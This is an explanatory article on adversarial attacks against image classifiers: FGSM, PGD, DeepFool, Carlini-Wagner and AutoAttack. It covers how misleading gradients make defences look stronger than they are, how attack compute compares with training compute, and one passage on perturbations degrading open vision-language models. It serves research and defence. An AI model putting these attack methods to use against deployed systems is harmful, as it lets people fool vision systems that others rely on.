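# The computing cost of adversarial attacks on image classifiers compared with the cost of training them

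## Image classifiers, adversarial perturbations and counting computation

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "container ship" or "golden retriever". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers. Developers set these numbers by training, in which they repeatedly run the network on labelled pictures and adjust the numbers slightly each time. An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberate change to a picture that makes a trained classifier mislabel it, often without a person noticing the change. Training a classifier takes a great deal of computation, while finding a perturbation usually takes very little. This difference affects how much protection a deployed vision system needs, and is studied in adversarial machine learning, the field concerned with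 attacks on learned models and defences against them.

### From pixels to a label

A digital colour picture is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, commonly take pictures of 224 × 224 pixels, or 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Here $x$ denotes the whole list, with every number scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The classifier is a function $f(x, \theta)$ that returns one score for each category, and the predicted label is the category with the highest score. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) worked with four ImageNet classifiers that have between 44.5 million and 197.8 million weights.

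In a forward pass, the network computes the scores from the pixels one layer at a time. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function, such as replacing negative results with zero. Its outputs become the inputs of the next layer.

Training uses a single number, called the loss, to measure how wrong the scores are. The usual method converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, then takes minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the correct category. A probability of 0.9 for the correct category gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6.

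The gradient of the loss is the list of its derivatives, each of which measures how fast the loss rises or falls as one variable changes. A backward pass computes them all together, starting at the loss and applying the chain rule layer by layer towards the input. In training, the variables are the weights, and the training program moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

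The same calculation can be continued back to the pixels. With the weights held fixed, it gives the input gradient, which has one derivative for each of the 150,528 pixel values. For a linear score, $w \cdot x + b$, the input gradient is $w$. For a deep network it differs from picture to picture, but computing it takes only one forward and one backward pass. Estimating it by changing each pixel value in turn and measuring the loss would take more than 150,000 forward passes. Gradient-based attacks use the input gradient to change $x$ in a way that raises the loss, whereas training changes $\theta$ to lower it.

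### What counts as an adversarial perturbation

Suppose a classifier gives the correct label $y$ to a picture $x$. A second picture $x' = x + \delta$ is an adversarial example, and $\delta$ an adversarial perturbation, if

$$\|x' - x\|_p \le \varepsilon, \qquad x' \in [0,1]^d, \qquad \arg\max_c f_c(x', \theta) \ne y.$$

Here $d$ is the number of pixel values and $f_c$ is the score for category $c$. The first condition keeps the change within the perturbation budget ε, the second keeps $x'$ a valid picture, and the third requires a wrong label. The budget is needed because a different picture may deserve a different label. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) says in its opening definition that, surprisingly, the labels can differ when the two pictures look identical to the human eye.

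The double bars denote a norm, a measure of the size of a change. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of attack algorithms, lists four norms that researchers typically use. The ℓ∞ norm is the greatest change to any one pixel value, the ℓ2 norm is Euclidean distance, the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and the ℓ0 norm is the number of values changed. One change can be larger than another under one norm and smaller under a different one, so a value of ε is meaningful only if its norm is stated. For example, shifting all 150,528 values by 8/255 gives an ℓ∞ size of about 0.03 and an ℓ2 size of about 12, while changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives a size of 1 under both norms.

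Most of the results on ordinary photographs use ℓ∞, often with ε = 8/255 or 4/255. Image files store each colour value in 8 bits as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the smallest step on a scale from 0 to 1 is 1/255. A budget of 8/255 lets every value change by up to eight steps, or about 3% of the full range. A red value of 120 can end anywhere from 112 to 128, while a value of 3 can end anywhere from 0 to 11 because values cannot fall below zero.

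The measured size of a perturbation depends on the pixel scale as well as the norm. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed a network's label for an ImageNet photograph with ε = 0.007. This was the smallest 8-bit step on the network's own pixel scale, although it is nearly twice 1/255, the same step on a scale from 0 to 1. In *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026), every budget refers to raw pixel values between 0 and 1, and the classifier does the conversion internally, so budgets are comparable across networks.

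A small norm is a rough proxy for "looks the same to a person". Shifting an image sideways by one pixel hardly alters its appearance but can change many pixel values by far more than 8/255. A classifier that is stable within a budget also does not necessarily classify images as people do. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images on which pairs of classifiers disagreed, using four classifiers whose training had made them more stable within 4/255. Sixty people then chose between the two competing labels. On the images generated to make a given classifier disagree with another, that classifier matched individual choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, which is about chance, while the majority choice of the other participants matched them at least 85% of the time.

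Cinà and colleagues explain that researchers pose the attacker's problem either as finding the most damaging change within a fixed budget, ε, or as finding the smallest change that alters the label. The fixed-budget version leads to the usual measure of a defence, robust accuracy, which is the share of test pictures that a classifier still labels correctly after a stated attack within a stated budget. The best of the four classifiers in the study by Reznik and colleagues labelled 79.7% of untouched pictures correctly and 62.3% under AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks, at ε = 4/255. The weakest fell from 71.0% to 42.2%. The accuracies under attack are upper bounds, since a stronger attack could lower them further.

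An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any of the wrong labels, of which ImageNet has 999 for each image, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier gives the wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand. An attacker may also want a margin of safety, because a perturbation that only just changes the label can fail after a slight adjustment to the classifier. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017) therefore looked for inputs that the classifier would get wrong with high confidence.

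### Noise, poisoned data and backdoors

Random noise of the same size is a much weaker disturbance. For a linear score, adding $\delta$ changes the score by $w \cdot \delta$, a sum with one term per pixel value. An attacker who knows $w$ can choose the direction of each change so that every term has the same sign. With random signs, the terms largely cancel, and their expected sum is zero. If all 150,528 weights have the same magnitude, the chosen perturbation moves the score about $\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 388$ times as far as random noise typically does.

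Deep networks are not linear, but an experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues supports the same conclusion. A network for handwritten digits mislabelled 89.4% of pictures altered by perturbations computed from the input gradient. The researchers then trained networks on digits with random noise added. This gave almost no protection against the gradient-based perturbations, with an error rate of 86.2% for one kind of noise and 90.4% for another.

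*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses "poisoning" for attacks during training, in which someone tampers with the training data or the model itself. An adversarial perturbation changes only the image given to the trained model, not the training data or the weights, and the taxonomy calls this an evasion attack.

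To create a backdoor, an attacker tampers with a classifier's training so that it gives the attacker's chosen label whenever a certain pattern, such as a small square of white pixels, appears in an image. Using the backdoor may then take no computation beyond pasting the pattern into an image. Adversarial perturbations don't require tampering with training, because they work on classifiers that honest developers trained on clean data.

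### The reports of 2013

Attacks on learned classifiers are older than modern image recognition. Vassilev and colleagues trace them to theoretical work in 1988 and to 2004 studies of spam filters, which were then linear classifiers. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and six colleagues drew attention to such attacks on neural networks with *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used a general-purpose optimisation routine to search for the smallest change to a picture, measured by the ℓ2 norm, that would make a network assign it to a category they had chosen.

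Goodfellow and colleagues recalled a year later that, on ImageNet, people could not tell the altered pictures from the originals. An altered picture often fooled other networks too, including ones with a different design or trained on different pictures. The search for such pictures was slow by later standards, and it took too much computation at the time to make generating adversarial examples in bulk and training on them a practical defence.

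Biggio and colleagues had independently developed a similar method in the same year. They followed the gradient of the classifier's score while keeping the altered input within a maximum distance of the original, and tested the method on handwritten digits and on a detector of malicious PDF files. The machine-learning conference ICLR (2024) named the paper by Szegedy and colleagues runner-up for its first Test of Time award, saying that the paper's idea "helped spawn the area of adversarial attacks".

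More than a decade of work has not removed this weakness, which also affects newer kinds of model. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), near-imperceptible perturbations of at most 16/255 lowered the accuracy of openly available models that answer questions about pictures. The drop in accuracy for one of these models, Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision, levelled off at around 10 percentage points.

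### What the attacker can see

Computing an input gradient requires the network's architecture and weights. An attack by someone who has both is called a white-box attack. Vassilev and colleagues define the term more broadly, to mean that the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data, although the gradient calculation does not use that data. They concede that full knowledge is a strong assumption but make it to test a system against the worst case.

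In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the weights and may only be able to submit pictures and read the outputs, which may be scores for every category or only the winning label. In many real situations the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights. Biggio and colleagues already considered an attacker with limited knowledge who collects similar data, trains a surrogate model and attacks the surrogate instead of the target.

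### Counting operations

An attack and a training run can be compared by counting the floating-point operations (FLOP) each requires. A FLOP is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two FLOP. Some software counts the pair as one, so figures for the same network can differ by a factor of two.

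The FLOP count can be calculated from the network's design. In a fully connected layer every input feeds every output, so a layer with 2,048 inputs and 1,000 outputs takes about 2 × 2,048 × 1,000, or 4.1 million, FLOP. A convolutional layer does far more arithmetic per weight because it reuses a small set of weights at many positions in the picture. A layer with 64 filters, each covering 3 × 3 positions in 64 channels, has 36,864 weights but takes about 231 million FLOP if its output grid is 56 × 56. The number of weights alone is therefore a poor guide to how much computation it takes to run an image classifier.

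The computation in a forward pass is the total across its layers. Epoch AI estimates that a backward pass in training takes about twice as much, because most layers need two calculations, each roughly the size of the forward one. One finds the derivatives for the layer's weights, and the other finds those for its inputs, which are needed to continue backwards.

Seconds would be a less stable unit, because they depend on the machine. In Epoch AI's sample of publications, the average peak speed of the hardware at 32-bit precision rose about fortyfold between 2012 and 2021, so a day of computing in one year is not comparable with a day in another. Dollar prices also vary with the hardware and the contract. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026), which measures the computation used in attacks on language models, counts FLOP because a fixed operation count can be converted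 into time, energy or money once the hardware and the price are known.

The number of steps in an attack is not a reliable measure of its computation, because some algorithms make one forward and one backward pass per step, while others add restarts or internal searches. Cinà and colleagues therefore cap the total number of passes when they compare attacks.

An operation count does not fully measure the time, hardware and labour that a job takes. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory, and Epoch AI measured convolutional networks running at between 30% and 75% of a single chip's peak speed. Two jobs with equal FLOP on the same chip could therefore differ in duration by a factor of two and a half. A job with few operations may still need more memory than a cheap machine has. Estimates of training compute usually cover only the final version of a model and omit experiments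 and abandoned runs. Operation counts also exclude the hours that people spend labelling training pictures and the hours that a specialist spends getting an attack to work on an unfamiliar system.

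## How gradient-based methods find a perturbation

Training changes the weights to lower the loss, whereas a gradient-based attack holds the weights fixed and changes the picture to raise it. If $L(\theta, x, y)$ is the loss on a picture $x$ with correct label $y$, and $\eta$ and $\alpha$ are small step sizes, the two basic updates are

$$\text{training: } \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta, x, y), \qquad \text{attack: } x \leftarrow x + \alpha\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y).$$

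The term $\nabla_x L$ is the input gradient. Attack methods differ mainly in how they keep the perturbation small, how many steps they take and which loss they use.

### The fast gradient sign method

The simplest of these methods is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. It makes a single change:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

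The sign function turns each positive derivative into +1 and each negative one into −1, so every pixel value moves by ε in the direction that raises the loss. The attacker then clips any value outside the range from 0 to 1.

The formula comes from treating the loss as linear near $x$, so that a change $\delta$ raises it by about $\delta \cdot \nabla_x L$. An ℓ∞ budget lets each pixel value change by up to ε, however much the others change. This increase is therefore largest when every pixel value moves by the full ε in the direction given by the sign of its own derivative. The size of the derivative affects how much that pixel value contributes to the increase, but not how far it should move.

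For example, suppose a linear classifier with four inputs has weights (2, −1, 3, −2) and no bias, and labels an input "positive" when its score is above zero. The input (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) has a score of 1.0 − 0.5 + 1.5 − 1.0 = 1.0. To lower the score, FGSM reduces the inputs with positive weights and increases those with negative weights, each by ε. With ε = 0.15, the input becomes (0.35, 0.65, 0.35, 0.65) and the score falls to 0.7 − 0.65 + 1.05 − 1.3 = −0.2, so the classifier no longer labels it "positive".

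| Weight | Old value | Change | New value | Weight × new value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | −0.15 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| −1 | 0.50 | +0.15 | 0.65 | −0.65 |
| 3 | 0.50 | −0.15 | 0.35 | 1.05 |
| −2 | 0.50 | +0.15 | 0.65 | −1.30 |

The score falls by 0.15 × (2 + 1 + 3 + 2) = 1.2, to −0.2, so the label flips. Changes of the same size with random signs would typically move the score by 0.15 × √(4 + 1 + 9 + 4), or about 0.64, in either direction. Of the 16 patterns of signs, only FGSM's flips the label. FGSM's change in the score is about twice the typical random one here, and the ratio grows with the number of inputs.

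For a linear classifier FGSM is exact, because no other change within the budget lowers the score further. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. But in a deep network the input gradient changes as the picture changes, so the signs computed at $x$ may be wrong for some pixels before those pixels have changed by the full ε. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio tested FGSM on the ImageNet classifier Inception v3, using all 50,000 validation pictures. FGSM halved the classifier's accuracy even at ε = 2/255, but accuracy then stayed about the same until ε reached 32/255.

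### Projected gradient descent

One remedy is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Kurakin and colleagues used steps of 1/255 and clipped the image after each step to keep it within the budget. With a budget of 8/255, they took ten steps. For budgets below 48/255, this method fooled Inception v3 more often than FGSM did.

The difference between FGSM and its iterative version is much larger when the attacker wants a particular wrong label. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) chose target labels at random for 1,000 ImageNet pictures. FGSM reached the target for only 2% of them, even though the researchers tried many values of ε for each picture. The iterative version reached it for 99%.

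Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard form of this idea. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big),$$

where $x^t$ is the picture after $t$ steps, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which returns the picture to the nearest allowed point. PGD climbs the loss despite its name, since raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative.

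Under an ℓ∞ budget, projection clips each pixel value to within ε of its original value and to the range from 0 to 1. In the four-input example, a first step with α = 0.1 gives (0.4, 0.6, 0.4, 0.6) and a score of 0.2. A second step would give (0.3, 0.7, 0.3, 0.7), which exceeds the budget of 0.15, so projection clips the values to (0.35, 0.65, 0.35, 0.65). PGD ends where FGSM did because a linear classifier has the same gradient signs everywhere. On a deep network, the signs can change between steps, and PGD can change direction with them. Under an ℓ2 budget, PGD moves along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and projection shortens any perturbation longer than ε.

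An attack may not reach the edge of the budget if its steps are too small, and it can jump back and forth over a good point if they are too large. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that with most fixed step sizes the loss levels off after a few iterations, which makes the number of iterations a poor guide to an attack's strength. Their version, Auto-PGD (APGD), starts with steps of 2ε, wide enough to cross a pixel's whole allowed range, and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, APGD halves the step size and resumes from the best picture so far. Across 43 classifiers, average robust accuracy was 54.0% under APGD and 54.8% under the fixed-step version that did best most often.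 APGD achieves this modest gain without tuning the step size for each classifier.

PGD usually starts at a random point within the budget instead of at the original picture. The loss can have many local peaks, and a run tends to end at one near its starting point, so several random starts give the attacker more chances to find a high peak. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of pictures. The runs ended at peaks that were far apart, but the loss at those peaks was very similar, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients of the loss would find much higher peaks, though they accepted that isolated ones might exist.

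Hou, Gao and Liu (2025) report in *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* that evaluations typically use 20, 50 or 100 steps. They compared the intermediate values inside a network from one PGD step to the next and found that these soon became nearly identical. Much of the later computation therefore repeats earlier work, so they designed a version of PGD that reuses a layer's previous output where its input has barely changed.

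### Searching for the smallest change

FGSM and PGD work within a fixed budget. A minimum-norm attack instead looks for the smallest change that alters the label:

$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_c f_c(x + \delta, \theta) \ne y, \quad x + \delta \in [0,1]^d.$$

A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's label for each image. The sizes of these perturbations across a set of images give the robust accuracy at every perturbation budget. Gradient descent cannot use the label directly, because the label changes in discrete jumps and has no useful derivative.

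Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, avoided this difficulty by starting from a case with an exact answer. For a linear classifier with score $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, the boundary between the labels is flat, and the shortest route to it under the ℓ2 norm is

$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w.$$

In the four-input example, $f(x) = 1$ and $\|w\|_2^2 = 18$, so DeepFool's perturbation $r$ is about (−0.11, 0.06, −0.17, 0.11). Its ℓ2 length is 0.24, compared with 0.30 for the FGSM perturbation, but it changes the third input by 0.17, which would exceed an ℓ∞ limit of 0.15. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the smallest sufficient perturbation changes every input by 1/8, or 0.125, so FGSM with ε = 0.12 would have failed on this example.

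For a deep network, DeepFool approximates the boundaries as flat, steps to the nearest one and repeats the calculation from the new point until the label changes. It lengthens the total change by 2% to carry the picture across the boundary. The procedure does not guarantee the smallest possible change, but on GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, its changes averaged 0.19% of the picture's ℓ2 length, compared with 4.7% for FGSM. This comparison somewhat favors DeepFool, because FGSM works to an ℓ∞ budget and the researchers used one value of ε for all pictures. That value was large enough to fool the network on 90% of them, so many pictures received a bigger change than they needed.

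Carlini and Wagner replaced the label condition with a penalty. To reach a target category $t$, their attack minimises

$$\|\delta\|_p + c \cdot \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} f_i(x+\delta, \theta) - f_t(x+\delta, \theta),\; 0\Big).$$

The second term is positive while any other category outscores the target, and zero otherwise. The constant $c$ balances the two terms. If it is too small, the picture hardly changes and keeps its label, and if it is too large, the search moves quickly to the target but changes the picture more than necessary. The attack therefore tries a series of values to narrow down the smallest $c$ that works. To compare possible penalties, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of $c$ per picture and took 10,000 gradient steps for each value.

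This thoroughness produced smaller perturbations, with an average ℓ2 size of 0.32 on Inception v3, against 0.91 for DeepFool. Some were so small that rounding pixel values to whole numbers, as an image file requires, could undo them. When that happened, the researchers had to repair the image by adjusting one value at a time. They also compared seven penalties. The best gave perturbations about a third the size of those from the worst, which was the cross-entropy loss. This is the usual training loss and the one that earlier work had most often suggested.

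### AutoAttack

By 2020, researchers had proposed many defences and tested each with attacks of their own choosing, so the published figures were hard to compare. Croce and Hein assembled AutoAttack to provide a common test that nobody has to tune. It combines four attacks and counts a picture as fooled if any of them succeeds:

- APGD with the cross-entropy loss, for 100 iterations.
- APGD with a loss based on ratios of scores, for 100 iterations towards each of nine target categories.
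- FAB, a minimum-norm attack, also for 100 iterations towards each of nine targets.
- Square Attack, which makes random changes, keeps those that help and uses only the classifier's output scores, for up to 5,000 queries.

The second attack uses the difference of logits ratio, or DLR, as its loss. For a correctly classified picture, the basic DLR is the gap between the highest and second-highest scores divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest, with the sign reversed. Multiplying every score by the same number doesn't change this ratio. In the comparison across 43 classifiers, replacing cross-entropy with DLR lowered average robust accuracy under APGD from 54.0% to 48.5%, a much larger effect than the adaptive step size had. The similar peaks that Mądry and colleagues found from 100,000 starts are therefore less reassuring than they seem, because every run maximized the same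 loss.

Croce and Hein introduced FAB in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019). Like DeepFool, it repeatedly approximates the decision boundary as flat, but it also pulls the image back towards the original. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so it can succeed when misleading gradients cause the other three attacks to fail.

For 48 of 49 published classifiers, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 classifiers and more than 30 points for eight. For the remaining classifier, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of a result that had taken 180 restarts of 200 iterations each.

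Three of these defences show why the test needs several attacks. For one, Mądry and colleagues trained their classifier on PGD perturbations. Another, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest outputs in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero. The third comes from a 2020 paper by Pang and colleagues. The table gives accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with ε of about 8/255.

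| | Mądry and colleagues | k-winners-take-all | Pang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched pictures | 87.1 | 79.3 | 93.5 |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 44.8 | 40.0 | 89.5 |
| APGD, DLR | 44.3 | 32.3 | 0.0 |
| FAB | 44.8 | 79.3 | 0.0 |
| Square Attack | 53.1 | 20.4 | 35.8 |
| All four combined | 44.0 | 18.5 | 0.0 |
| Reported in the original paper | 47.0 | 52.4 | 31.4 |

The third defence gave no protection within the budget, while the first lost only three points from its reported figure. But a tester who used only APGD with cross-entropy would have ranked the third far above the first.

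AutoAttack has since become a standard measure of robustness. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, lists each classifier's accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy known under any attack. The leaderboard covered more than 120 defences by the time *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* appeared in 2022. Croce and Hein described AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

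### Comparing the attacks with one another

AttackBench, by Cinà and colleagues, ranks attacks, whereas RobustBench ranks defences. The researchers collected 102 implementations of 20 attacks from six software libraries and from the inventors' own code. They ran them on five CIFAR-10 classifiers, then dropped some that had done badly and ran the rest on four ImageNet classifiers. Each implementation could make at most 2,000 passes per image, forward and backward combined, which allows about 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. For attacks that need a fixed perturbation budget ε, the researchers tried different values within the same cap to find the smallest that worked.

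For each image, the researchers took the smallest successful perturbation from any of the attacks as the best known answer. They call an attack's score its optimality, and it measures how closely the attack matches those answers over the whole range of budgets. A score of 100% means that the attack matches them all.

Under the ℓ∞ norm, APGD with several target classes ranked first on both datasets, scoring 97.6% on CIFAR-10 and 99.2% on ImageNet. Ordinary APGD scored 97.5% on CIFAR-10, using about 775 forward and 755 backward passes per image. FGSM used only 40 forward and 20 backward passes and scored 62.9%. DDN ranked first under ℓ2, and σ-zero ranked first by a clear margin under ℓ0, where the aim is to change as few values as possible. None of the first-place attacks used a fixed step size, and nearly all the high-ranking ones set the length of a step independently of the length of the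 gradient, as PGD does with the sign function. No attack reached 100%, which supports AutoAttack's approach of combining several.

Different implementations of the same attack sometimes gave very different results. On CIFAR-10 under the ℓ1 norm, the original code for APGD scored 90.9%, while the version in a library called ART scored about 26%. ART's version made five random starts instead of one, so it used up its passes before it could explore smaller budgets. On ImageNet under the ℓ∞ norm, the original code scored 39.1%, while a version in another library, AdvLib, which used the DLR loss by default instead of cross-entropy, scored 97%. Cinà and colleagues also found five programming errors, some of which made attacks crash. A robust accuracy figure therefore depends on the code and settings as well as on the attack.

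### When gradients mislead

Multiplying all the weights of the four-input classifier by 1,000 makes it look robust without making it any harder to fool. The original input now scores 1,000 instead of 1, but every input keeps its label, so the perturbation that flipped the label still flips it, with a score of −200. With the usual loss for two categories, $\log(1 + e^{-\text{score}})$, the input gradient now contains a factor of about $e^{-1000}$, which rounds to zero at 32-bit precision. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM does not change the input. A tester who relied on FGSM would wrongly conclude that the classifier withstands a budget of 0.15.

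Something very similar happened with defensive distillation, a defence that had appeared to cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. It trains a network with its scores divided by a constant, often 100, and removes the division when the network is in use. Carlini and Wagner found that the scores of a distilled network were many times larger than normal, and that the gradients of its loss usually rounded to zero. Their attack uses the scores before they are converted to probabilities, and it succeeded on every picture they tried. The average ℓ2 change it needed on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.33 to 0.60, so distillation made the network slightly harder to attack, but much less so than the 0.5% figure had suggested.

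In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from the 2018 ICLR conference that were said to withstand white-box attacks but had no mathematical proof. Seven relied on uninformative gradients, and the researchers broke six of those completely and one partly. Some of the defences included an operation with no useful derivative, such as a filter that cleans up the image before classification. Others made random choices on each run, so that a single gradient reflected only one of many possible outcomes, or chained so many computations together that the gradient became too small or too large to be useful.

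An attacker can work around each of these obstacles. A filter meant to leave the picture nearly unchanged has a derivative close to that of the identity function, so the attack can run the filter on the forward pass and ignore it on the backward pass. Against a randomised defence, the attack can average the gradient over many runs. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients per step against three randomised classifiers and found each less robust than its developers had reported.

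Athalye and colleagues listed five signs that gradients are misleading an attack:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some pictures.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient-based attack missed.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

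A properly working attack should not produce any of these results. The second occurred with the k-winners-take-all network. Square Attack, which uses only the network's output scores, reduced its accuracy to 20.4%, while FAB, which has full access to the weights, caused no additional misclassifications. A tiny change to this network's input alters which outputs each layer keeps, so the gradient at one point gives little information about the loss nearby.

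A defence that shows none of these signs may still have misleading gradients. Athalye and colleagues cautioned that their list might not cover every case, but other researchers treated it as a sufficient test. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) studied defences that add random noise inside the network and concluded that the checklist cannot show whether the apparent robustness of these defences comes from misleading gradients.

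Even attacks designed for a specific defence can overstate its robustness. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen published defences, nearly all of which had already faced attacks tailored to them, and found all thirteen less robust than their papers had stated. The new attacks were mostly simpler than the originals, usually plain gradient descent with a better-chosen loss, but no single one would have worked against every defence. They concluded that nobody can automate this kind of testing, which limits how much a fixed set of attacks such as AutoAttack can establish on its own.

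A failed attack shows only that one search, with a particular loss and number of steps, did not find a perturbation. Athalye and colleagues point out that one successful attack is enough to break a defence, whereas its developer has to show that no attack can succeed. For a few classifiers, a mathematical proof provides part of that guarantee. Croce and Hein tested one such network on handwritten digits, with ε = 0.3. Its developers had proved that its robust accuracy was at least 93.32%, and AutoAttack lowered the measured figure to 93.96%, so the true value lies between the two.

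## The cost of one attack against the cost of training

Attacks require little computation partly because computing an input gradient takes only about twice as much arithmetic as running the network once, even though the gradient contains 150,528 derivatives for a typical ImageNet picture.

### The cheap gradient principle

When a program computes one number from many inputs, such as a classifier's loss from an image's pixels, reverse-mode automatic differentiation can compute all the derivatives exactly. This takes a small multiple of the computation needed for one run of the program, and the multiple does not depend on the number of inputs. This result is called the cheap gradient principle. Backpropagation, the usual way of computing gradients in neural networks, is a special case of the method. Until the 1980s, it seemed almost obvious that finding all the derivatives required about as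 much computation as one run per input, according to *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work.

Reverse-mode automatic differentiation treats a program as a sequence of simple operations, such as additions and multiplications. It first runs the program forwards and stores every intermediate value. It then works backwards from the result, using the chain rule to find how the result depends on each stored value. For example, suppose a program multiplies a = 2, b = 3, c = 4 and h = 5 by computing p = a × b, then q = p × c, then r = q × h. The backward pass starts with r = q × h, then moves to q = p × c, and finally to p = a × b.

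| Quantity | Value | Derivative of r with respect to it |
|---|---|---|
| r = q × h | 120 | 1 |
| h | 5 | q = 24 |
| q = p × c | 24 | h = 5 |
| c | 4 | 5 × p = 30 |
| p = a × b | 6 | 5 × c = 20 |
| b | 3 | 20 × a = 40 |
| a | 2 | 20 × b = 60 |

The reverse sweep saves work by reusing derivatives. For example, it calculates the derivative for p once and uses it for both a and b. With 150,528 inputs, the forward run would take about 150,000 multiplications and the reverse sweep about 300,000. Calculating each derivative separately, as the product of all the other inputs, would take about 22.7 billion.

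Computing the gradient takes few operations because each elementary operation has only one or two inputs, and the backward sweep handles each operation once. An addition or a multiplication takes one operation on the forward run and at most one multiplication and one addition per input on the way back, for a total of at most five. Bolte, Boustany and colleagues (2022), in *On the Complexity of Nonsmooth Automatic Differentiation*, proved that the limit of five times the computation of one run also holds for programs that use ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Earlier proofs covered smooth functions, but ReLU has no derivative at zero. Software picks a value there, and the gradient it computes is still the true one at almost every input.

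Published limits differ because researchers count different things. *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) gives a guaranteed limit of six and a typical figure of two to three. A 1983 proof by Walter Baur and Volker Strassen gives a limit of three, but Gasnikov and colleagues point out that this limit ignores additions and multiplications by constants.

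Baydin and colleagues also timed the reverse mode against numerical differentiation, which changes the inputs one at a time. Their test function was a formula for the free energy of a mixed fluid. With 8 variables, numerical differentiation took 6.9 times as long as evaluating the formula, and with 50 variables it took 28.6 times as long. The reverse mode took 2.2 times as long with 8 variables and 2.0 times as long with 50.

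The principle applies to programs with a single output, such as the loss. DeepFool compares the boundaries with several categories, so it needs a backward pass for each one. Second derivatives take much more computation. Gasnikov and colleagues explain that the computation needed to find all of them grows with the number of inputs. For an ImageNet picture, there are about 22.7 billion second derivatives, and finding them would take on the order of 150,000 gradient calculations, which is a good reason for attacks to rely on first derivatives. The reverse sweep also needs access to the program's individual operations, so an attacker without the weights has to estimate gradients from queries, which takes much more computation.

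The main drawback of the reverse mode is its memory use, because the reverse sweep needs values from the forward run. Software can store fewer of these values and recompute the rest. Memory use is more of a problem in training, which usually processes many images at once, than in an attack on a single image.

### Three forward passes for training, two for an attack

Suppose a fully connected layer has weights $W$, receives a list of inputs $h$ and produces $z = Wh$. On the backward pass, the layer receives $\delta$, the derivatives of the loss with respect to $z$. Three calculations are then possible:

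$$z = Wh, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = W^\top \delta, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \delta h^\top.$$

The forward pass through a layer takes one computation, and the backward pass takes two, one to find the derivatives for the layer's inputs and one to find those for its weights. Each of the three computations takes about one multiplication and one addition per weight.

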